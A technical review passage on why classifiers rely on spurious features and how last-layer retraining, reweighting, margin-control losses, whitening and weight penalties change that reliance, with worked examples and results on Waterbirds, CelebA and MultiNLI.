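DFR's success is consistent with the earlier theorems because DFR uses different data, does not aim for the largest margin, and is judged by accuracy instead of by whether the spurious weight is zero.

The theorem of Wald and colleagues does not cover balanced groups. In their model, balanced groups have equally many majority examples, with θ₁ = 1, and minority examples, with θ₂ = −1. For samples of equal size, the theorem requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, which means the second environment gives little evidence against the spurious feature. Balanced groups give as much evidence against the feature as for it. Balancing also reduces geometric skew, since the minority now makes up half of the data.

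Balancing the groups does not guarantee that the classifier will ignore the spurious feature. The four groups of blurry and unmistakable birds are already the same size, so step 3 changes nothing, and logistic regression without a penalty still converges to the direction (0.4, 0.3).

The penalty in step 4 can help, but a weak ℓ1 penalty still leads to the direction of (0.4, 0.3), because those absolute weights sum to 0.7, compared with 1 for the clean classifier. If the penalty starts high enough to keep both weights at zero and then falls gradually, the first weight to become nonzero belongs to the feature with the largest average product with the label. This average is 2.5 for the core feature and 0 for the background. If the penalty is a multiplier times the sum of the absolute weights, the core feature gets weight once the multiplier drops below 1.25, and the background gets none until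 it drops below about 0.27, so the classifier is exactly clean between these values.

If the majority outnumbers the minority 9 to 1, the averages become 1.3 and 1.6, and the background gets weight first. At any penalty strength, the classifier then either uses the background or ignores both features. In this example, balancing the data solves the problem, but only if the penalty is strong enough. Weighting the minority ninefold would have the same effect as balancing, since the penalty keeps that effect from fading.

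On real features, even DFR is unlikely to make the classifier ignore the background completely, and a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% does not show that it does.

### Why retraining helps

Retraining the last layer sometimes seemed to help even without balanced data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported in 2023 that retraining could greatly improve worst-group accuracy when group labels were used only to choose between models. Some of the improvements came from retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set. This was puzzling because such data contain no new evidence against the spurious feature.

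Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that retraining on held-out data helps because of *neural collapse*. Late in training, the features of all training examples in a class tend to shrink towards the class average. The majority group would dominate that average and bias the last layer. Held-out features would not have collapsed, so a new last layer trained on them might approach a max-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

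Their experiments did not support this idea. The spread of features within each class stayed well above zero, even after more than three times the usual training, and was similar on held-out data. The retrained last layer was still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was only 0.27 to 0.29, and on CivilComments it was close to zero.

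They then varied the size of the minority groups relative to the majority groups from 5% to 100%, separately for the original training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to reduce accuracy when the held-out set was worse balanced. The results were close to those from training the whole network on data with the same balance as the held-out set, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

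Hill and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from better group balance. In the earlier Waterbirds experiments, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with an unsuitable class-balancing method, which left more room for improvement.

Group labels are not always necessary for balancing. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) uses the original network's mistakes instead. It retrains the last layer on held-out data from the training distribution and gives each example a weight proportional to

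exp(−γp̂),

after adjusting for class size, where p̂ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p̂ = 0.95. A network that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on minority images, so these images get more weight. Such weights would wear off eventually if the held-out data are separable, but the slow convergence that Hill and colleagues measured suggests that they last long enough to be useful.

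Equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best balance for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

### When the encoder misses the core feature

A retrained last layer cannot use a core feature that the encoder has not learned. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for such cases using Dominoes, which are images made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is harder to recognise and is another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck.

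When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the network relied on it completely and scored 0% in the worst group. A logistic regression fitted to balanced data recovered the core feature with high accuracy if the bottom half showed a digit or clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top digit disagreed with the label in just 1% of training images, the regression's accuracy was close to the best achievable in all three versions. Even a few minority examples can apparently make the encoder learn the core feature.

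*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies the start of this process in a two-layer network. In an XOR task, the label depends on whether two signs agree, so neither sign is informative alone. The paper proves that in the first phase of training, each neuron's weight on the spurious feature comes to have the same sign as the neuron's output weight. This phase is extremely short, taking a number of steps proportional to log log d, where d is the number of inputs. An early preference for the spurious feature does not rule out learning the core feature later, as the Dominoes experiments show.

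Even when an encoder has learned a useful feature, retraining the last layer may achieve less than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard network trained on ImageNet classified these images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%.

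### When the core feature is noisier

Noise also influences how much of the core feature ends up in the representation. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a regression task in which the target y equals a core signal plus noise with variance η²_core. During training, the spurious features equal y, multiplied by a fixed vector, plus noise with variance η²_spu. At test time they contain only noise. The model is a two-layer linear network, trained on unlimited data. Its best training solution multiplies the core signal by

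α = η²_spu/(η²_core + η²_spu)

and the spurious signal by 1 − α, so it relies more on whichever signal is less noisy.

In the simplest case, the encoder has a single output, which is a fixed mixture of the core and spurious signals. Retraining the last layer can only rescale this output, so increasing the core part also increases the spurious noise. Suppose the core signal has variance 1. If the core noise has variance 0.1 and the spurious noise 0.4, the encoder's weight on the core signal, α, is 0.8. The mean squared error after retraining is then 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the best possible predictor. If the noise levels are swapped, α is 0.2 and the error is 1.02, while the best possible error is 0.40.

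Ye and colleagues prove bounds for encoders with more outputs. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the test error after retraining is at most

1 + η²_core/η²_spu

times the best possible error, once training has converged. When the core noise is larger, the test error is at least

1 + c·η²_core/(2η²_spu)

times the best possible error. The factor c is at most 1 and depends on the core features and the trained encoder. Retraining can therefore fail badly when the core feature is much noisier, unless c is very small.

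To test this on Waterbirds, they added core noise by flipping some of the labels and kept the spurious noise at 5%. They compared an encoder trained on these data with the pretrained encoder it started from, retraining the last layer in both cases. Training the encoder improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without core noise, but it was already harmful at 6% core noise and reduced accuracy by 5.5 points at 10%. At those noise levels, training left the encoder with worse features than it started with.

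Their remedy, Freeze then Train, first uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in the pretrained features, without using the labels. It then freezes these features and trains the rest of the representation in the ordinary way. In their linear model, this reaches the best possible test error for almost all noise levels, provided it freezes enough features. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, it raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 87.6% to 92.4%. Without core noise, it was slightly worse than ordinary training (94.5% against 95.0%). These figures are not comparable with those for DFR above, because Ye and colleagues used two groups defined by background alone.

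Most of the benefit at high noise seems to come from not using the labels. A representation made entirely of frozen components reached 93.1% at 10% core noise.

### When the features are mixed

Even if an encoder mixes the core feature with the spurious one in the same coordinates, a linear classifier can combine those coordinates so that their spurious parts cancel. This requires enough independent coordinates and enough suitable data to find the right combination.

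Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to separate bird features from background features in Waterbirds images. They used a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet and fitted the last layer without a penalty. With all 2,048 of the encoder's output coordinates, worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. They then measured how strongly each coordinate responded to the bird and to the background, and kept the 100 that responded most to the bird. This raised accuracy to only 67.7%. In another encoder, DINOv2, they found no benefit from selecting coordinates this way, probably because each one mixed bird and background features.

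Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained a linear map that divides the features into three parts. The first part must predict the bird, the second must predict the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original features. A further penalty makes the first two parts as independent as possible. They repeated minority images during this training so that all groups counted equally, because independence would be the wrong goal if bird and background were correlated.

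A last layer that used only the bird part reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy, and keeping only that part's 20 main directions of variation raised this to 81.7%. A last layer fitted to the original features of test images with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The separated features came close to this even though their last layer was trained on biased data. The linear map that separated the features used the group labels to make a better classifier easier to find. It did not add information, because a linear map followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier on the original features.

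Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing in image networks to *global average pooling*. A convolutional network produces a grid of values for each feature, one for each location in the image, and pooling replaces the grid with its average. In Dominoes images, which have a digit in one half and a photograph in the other, they found that individual locations usually responded to only one half. Pooling combined these responses into a single number.

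They measured how much a network's output relied on the core feature by replacing one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image. If replacing the core half changes the output by E_core and replacing the spurious half changes it by E_spu, the score is the average of

E_core/(E_core + E_spu).

| Method | Core-reliance score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
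| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

Deep Attention Reweighting replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module, trained together with the last layer on balanced data, computes the weights for each image. The module can therefore exclude locations that show the digit before pooling mixes them with the rest.

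The scores show that the classifier still relied considerably on the digit after DFR. They do not show that every linear classifier on the pooled features must do so, since a different penalty or more balanced data might have produced one that relied on the digit less. Dominoes images are also an easy case for a method based on location, because the core and spurious features never overlap. In CelebA, by contrast, gender and hair colour can affect the same parts of the image.

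## Changing the loss or the scale of the features

On separable data, ordinary training favours classifiers with small weights, and therefore features with large values, because doubling a feature halves the weight needed for the same effect on the score. This tendency depends on the logistic loss, which keeps falling as scores grow, and on the scale the encoder gives each feature. Changing either can make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature, but on some datasets neither change helps.

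### Equal margins

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* proposes giving every training example the same margin (its score in favor of the correct label) instead of maximizing the smallest margin. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives all examples equal margins if that feature equals the label. A classifier that relies on the background tends to give majority examples larger margins than minority examples.

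Theorem 2 of the paper uses the same data as its result on max-margin classifiers. The core feature is the label, the spurious feature is +B or −B, and the other features are Gaussian noise. Suppose that there are fewer features than training examples, and that for some b > 0 a linear classifier satisfies

y(w·x) = b

on every training example. Then, with probability 1, its weight on the core feature is b and all its other weights are zero.

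The condition amounts to one linear equation per example, with the weights as unknowns. The clean classifier solves all of them. If the training set contains both majority and minority examples, the randomness of the noise features rules out a second solution. Without a minority, the spurious feature would be a multiple of the core feature, and the equations would hold however the weight was divided between the two.

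When there are more features than examples, equalising the scores is not enough by itself, because a classifier can do it by memorising. In the earlier example of memorising the minority, if the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, the max-margin classifier would already give every training example a score of exactly 1 but still get new minority examples wrong. The paper acknowledges that equal scores no longer determine a single classifier in this case, but argues from its experiments that they still help when combined with a penalty on the weights.

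### Losses that discourage high scores

To push training towards equal margins, the paper uses four losses that fall as an example's score rises to a certain level and then increase again. It calls them *margin control*. Write m for the score on the correct side. The simplest of the losses is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + c·m²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.1, it is lowest at a score of about 1.18. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this loss in 2021 under the name *spectral decoupling*, with a different justification.

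Another version replaces m² with log(1 + m²), which penalises very high scores less severely. A "stitched" loss follows the logistic loss up to a chosen score and then mirrors it, so overshooting by some amount costs as much as falling short by the same amount. A "damped" loss applies the logistic loss to

m·(1 − σ(m/T)),

where σ is the logistic function and T is a positive constant. This expression peaks at m ≈ 1.278T. (The paper's main text gives 0.278T, which is the height of the peak.)

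On the paper's linear task, ordinary training had done worse than chance, but training with the new losses reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data.

On the standard benchmarks, the paper compared them with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell is for models chosen using group labels on validation data, and the second is for models chosen without group labels.

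| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

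The advantage is clearest without group labels, when Just Train Twice does worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. In the experiments described earlier, Deep Feature Reweighting had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it needs group labels to fit its last layer.

These results are averages over only two runs. They also do not test the theorem directly, because they come from training whole networks. The classes were unbalanced, so the paper used versions of the losses that treat the two classes differently. These versions encourage equal scores within each class but not across the whole dataset.

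Ordinary training was sensitive to the learning rate and weight penalty. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations of these settings, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. The paper suggests that a high learning rate and a strong penalty also keep scores from growing, and so have an effect similar to margin control.

### What whitening changes

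Whitening changes the scale of the features but not the loss. In their paper on whitening linear probes, Holstege and colleagues show how this affects the max-margin classifier.

Centre the features and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions u_k along which they vary without correlation. Let λ_k be the variance along u_k. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, √λ_k. To keep every score the same, the weight on that component must become

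v_k = √λ_k · (u_k·w).

The squared norm of the original weights is therefore

‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k.

Here v_k² is the variance that component k contributes to the score. For the same contribution, a component with a variance of 25 adds 1/25 as much to the squared norm as one with a variance of 1. This creates the preference for large features, which also arises under a penalty of fixed strength on ‖w‖².

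After whitening, the max-margin classifier minimises Σ v_k² instead. This sum is the variance of the score over the n training examples:

Σ v_k² = (1/(n − 1)) Σ mᵢ²,

where mᵢ is example i's score on its correct side. The new problem is to make the sum of squared scores as small as possible while keeping each score at 1 or above. If some classifier gives every example a score of exactly 1, it solves this problem, so whitening leads to equal margins whenever they are possible. By Theorem 2, the result is exactly clean if the core feature equals the label and there are fewer features than examples.

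Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier on centred features, spectral decoupling is equivalent to logistic regression on whitened features with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights. *Standardisation*, a more common step that gives each coordinate unit variance, does not have the same effect as whitening because the coordinates can remain correlated.

### A noisy core feature

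If the core feature is slightly noisy, whitening no longer makes the classifier exactly clean. Theorem 1 of Holstege and colleagues assumes balanced classes and a core feature equal to the label plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The spurious feature is B times the sum of a value of ±1 and independent noise of the same variance, and ρ is the correlation between that value and the label. There are also q pure noise features. As the numbers of examples and noise features grow together, with q/n approaching a limit ψ above 1, the weights converge to

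w_core = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²),

w_sp = ρσ² / (B((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)).

For ρ = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and B = 5, the limits are 0.973 and 0.004, as mentioned earlier. The limits equal the least-squares coefficients for unlimited data. The spurious weight is nonzero because a second noisy measurement still helps predict the label, and it vanishes as σ goes to zero. The spurious contribution to the score, B·w_sp, does not depend on the feature's size B.

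The weights can be far from these limits on a sample of ordinary size. The following estimate is not in the paper, but it follows from the last steps of the proof. Let S be the covariance matrix of the core and spurious features, β their covariances with the label, and σ²_ε the total variance of the noise features. The weights for n examples are then roughly

(S + cI)⁻¹β, with c = σ²_ε(1/n − 1/q).

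In the paper's simulation, n = 1,000 and σ_ε = 20. With 2,000 noise features, c is 0.2, and the estimate gives a core weight of 0.64 and a spurious weight of 0.057. The spurious feature contributes about 44% as much to a typical score as the core feature. With a hundred times as many examples and noise features, that ratio would fall below 3%.

In the perpendicular-noise example above, the max-margin classifier already gives all examples equal scores, so whitening would leave it essentially unchanged. The theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that the total noise variance stays fixed as the number of examples grows, which makes c approach zero.

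Whitening can also amplify noise. When there are about as many features as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample by chance. Whitening divides by their tiny standard deviations, which lets the classifier use these directions to memorise the training set. With the settings above, the theorem implies that the noise features give a new example's score a standard deviation of about 0.1/√(ψ − 1). This is 0.1 when ψ = 2, but when ψ = 1.01 it is 1, as large as the core feature's contribution.

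In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, whitening with the plain sample covariance performed poorly when q and n were equal. They therefore use a *shrinkage estimator* by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, which adjusts each estimated variance but keeps the directions. With this estimator, whitening gave almost perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still did much better than ordinary training when there were more. But on the real benchmarks, the shrinkage estimator was not significantly better than the plain covariance.

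### Whitening real representations

For their main experiments, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT model on MultiNLI. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its features, with a penalty on the squared weights. They chose the penalty without group labels.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also brought a significant improvement on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

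They measured how strongly each classifier relied on high-variance directions and found that whitening reduced this reliance for all three datasets. But whitening can only help if the spurious feature is among those directions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the negation words in MultiNLI, which may also be needed for the task, are not.

Adding whitening to last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, both for Deep Feature Reweighting and for the variant that finds hard examples from the original network's mistakes. In these experiments, the validation set had the same kind of imbalance as the training set, with only 13 images in its smallest group, so each balanced sample contained just 52 images. Whitening might help less with a larger balanced sample.

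On the other two datasets, whitening did not significantly improve the worst-group accuracy of either method. Adding whitening to NeuronTune, a method that removes suspect coordinates before retraining, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Holstege and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the retraining methods having already reduced reliance on high-variance directions.

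### When core features differ in strength

Neither equal margins nor whitening helps on the four points, where blurry birds have a core value of ±1 and unmistakable ones ±4. The calculation comes from neither paper. Equal scores require

w_core + 2w_sp = 4w_core − 2w_sp.

The only solutions are multiples of (0.4, 0.3), the max-margin classifier that misclassifies the blurry waterbird on land. All four margin-control losses give this same direction, because each is lowest when every example has the same score. Whitening also gives (0.4, 0.3), because this classifier gives every example a score of 1.

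The guarantees fail here because the core feature varies in size between examples. A clean classifier gives the unmistakable birds four times the score of the blurry ones, and a method that aims for equal scores uses the background to remove the difference. The data that Theorem 2 covers has no such difference. Holstege and colleagues allow small variations in the core feature, but these are independent of the background.

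Equal margins can turn a harmless spurious weight into a harmful one. In the earlier variant with background values of ±0.1, the max-margin classifier correctly classified the blurry waterbird on land, at (1, −0.1). The equal-margin classifier, (0.4, 6), misclassifies it with a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Whitening removes the advantage of a large spurious feature, but it produces the same error here because it also removes the protection that comes from a small one.

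### How a penalty on the weights affects reliance

Penalising the squared weights, a common remedy for memorisation, can make a classifier rely more on the spurious feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* reports an example with 800 features and 1,000 training examples. A penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger coefficients made it lower than it was with no penalty.

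*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses this effect for *ridge regression*, which minimises the mean squared error plus c‖w‖². The target is a linear function of the core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no further information about the target.

The paper measures a model's reliance on spurious features by pairing one example's spurious features with the core features of an unrelated example. Reliance is the covariance between the model's prediction for this mixed input and the first example's target. It is zero if the model ignores the spurious features.

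With no penalty and enough examples to determine the weights, this measure averages to zero over the label noise, because ordinary least squares recovers the true weights apart from random errors, and the true weights on the spurious features are zero. A penalty pulls the solution away from the true weights and spreads weight across correlated features.

The paper's Theorem 1 gives the amount for Gaussian data when the numbers of features and examples are large and of similar size. The measure is then close to a formula that depends on the true weights, the covariance matrix Σ of all the features and an effective penalty τ. This τ is the solution of

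1 − c/τ = (1/n) · trace((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

For one core feature with variance 1 and one spurious feature with standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the paper's formula for reliance works out to

τρ²s² / ((1 + τ)(s² + τ) − ρ²s²).

The table evaluates it at ρ = 0.8. For comparison, the best predictor that used only the spurious feature would score 0.64.

| Spurious scale s | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
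|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.112 | 0.190 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.138 | 0.444 | 0.434 | 0.127 |

Reliance on the spurious feature is low when the penalty is weak or when it is so strong that all weights are close to zero. At intermediate strengths, reliance is much higher if the spurious feature is large. The paper proves upper bounds that follow the same pattern for many features. One of these bounds grows with the largest variance of the spurious features in any direction, and also when the core features nearly determine the spurious ones.

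Whitening all the features together would remove the effect in this model. The penalty would then shrink every weight by the same factor, so a spurious weight of zero would stay at zero.

The penalty that minimises test loss on familiar data also makes the model rely somewhat on the spurious features. The paper proves this for uncorrelated core features with unit variance and enough examples relative to the number of features. As the penalty grows from zero, the test loss at first falls, because the penalty limits the influence of label noise. Where the loss is lowest, reliance on the spurious features is positive and still rising with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on familiar data therefore produces a model that uses the spurious features, although they contain no extra information.

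An experiment with CIFAR10 photographs of boats and trucks is consistent with this. Partly whitening the background pixels reduced reliance on the background but raised the loss on familiar data.

Even without an explicit penalty, a model with many more parameters than examples can behave as if it had one. The paper proves this for regression on fixed random features, like those in the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. If the number of random features grows fast enough, the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs, with an effective penalty that stays positive even when c is zero. This penalty depends on how nonlinear the random features are. With 2,000 examples and 800 inputs, it was about 0.05 for tanh and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function. Reliance on the spurious features was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the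 nearly linear function.

The result for unpenalised regression assumes that the target is a linear function of the core features plus noise. This assumption fails in the four-point dataset because core values of 1 and 4 have the same label. Least squares without a penalty again gives (0.4, 0.3). With equal groups, a penalty of strength c changes the ratio w_sp/w_core from 3/4 to 3/(4 + c), so a penalty above 2 classifies the blurry waterbird on land correctly. If the majority outnumbers the minority 9 to 1, the ratio rises with the penalty, from 0.75 towards 1.23, and the error gets worse.
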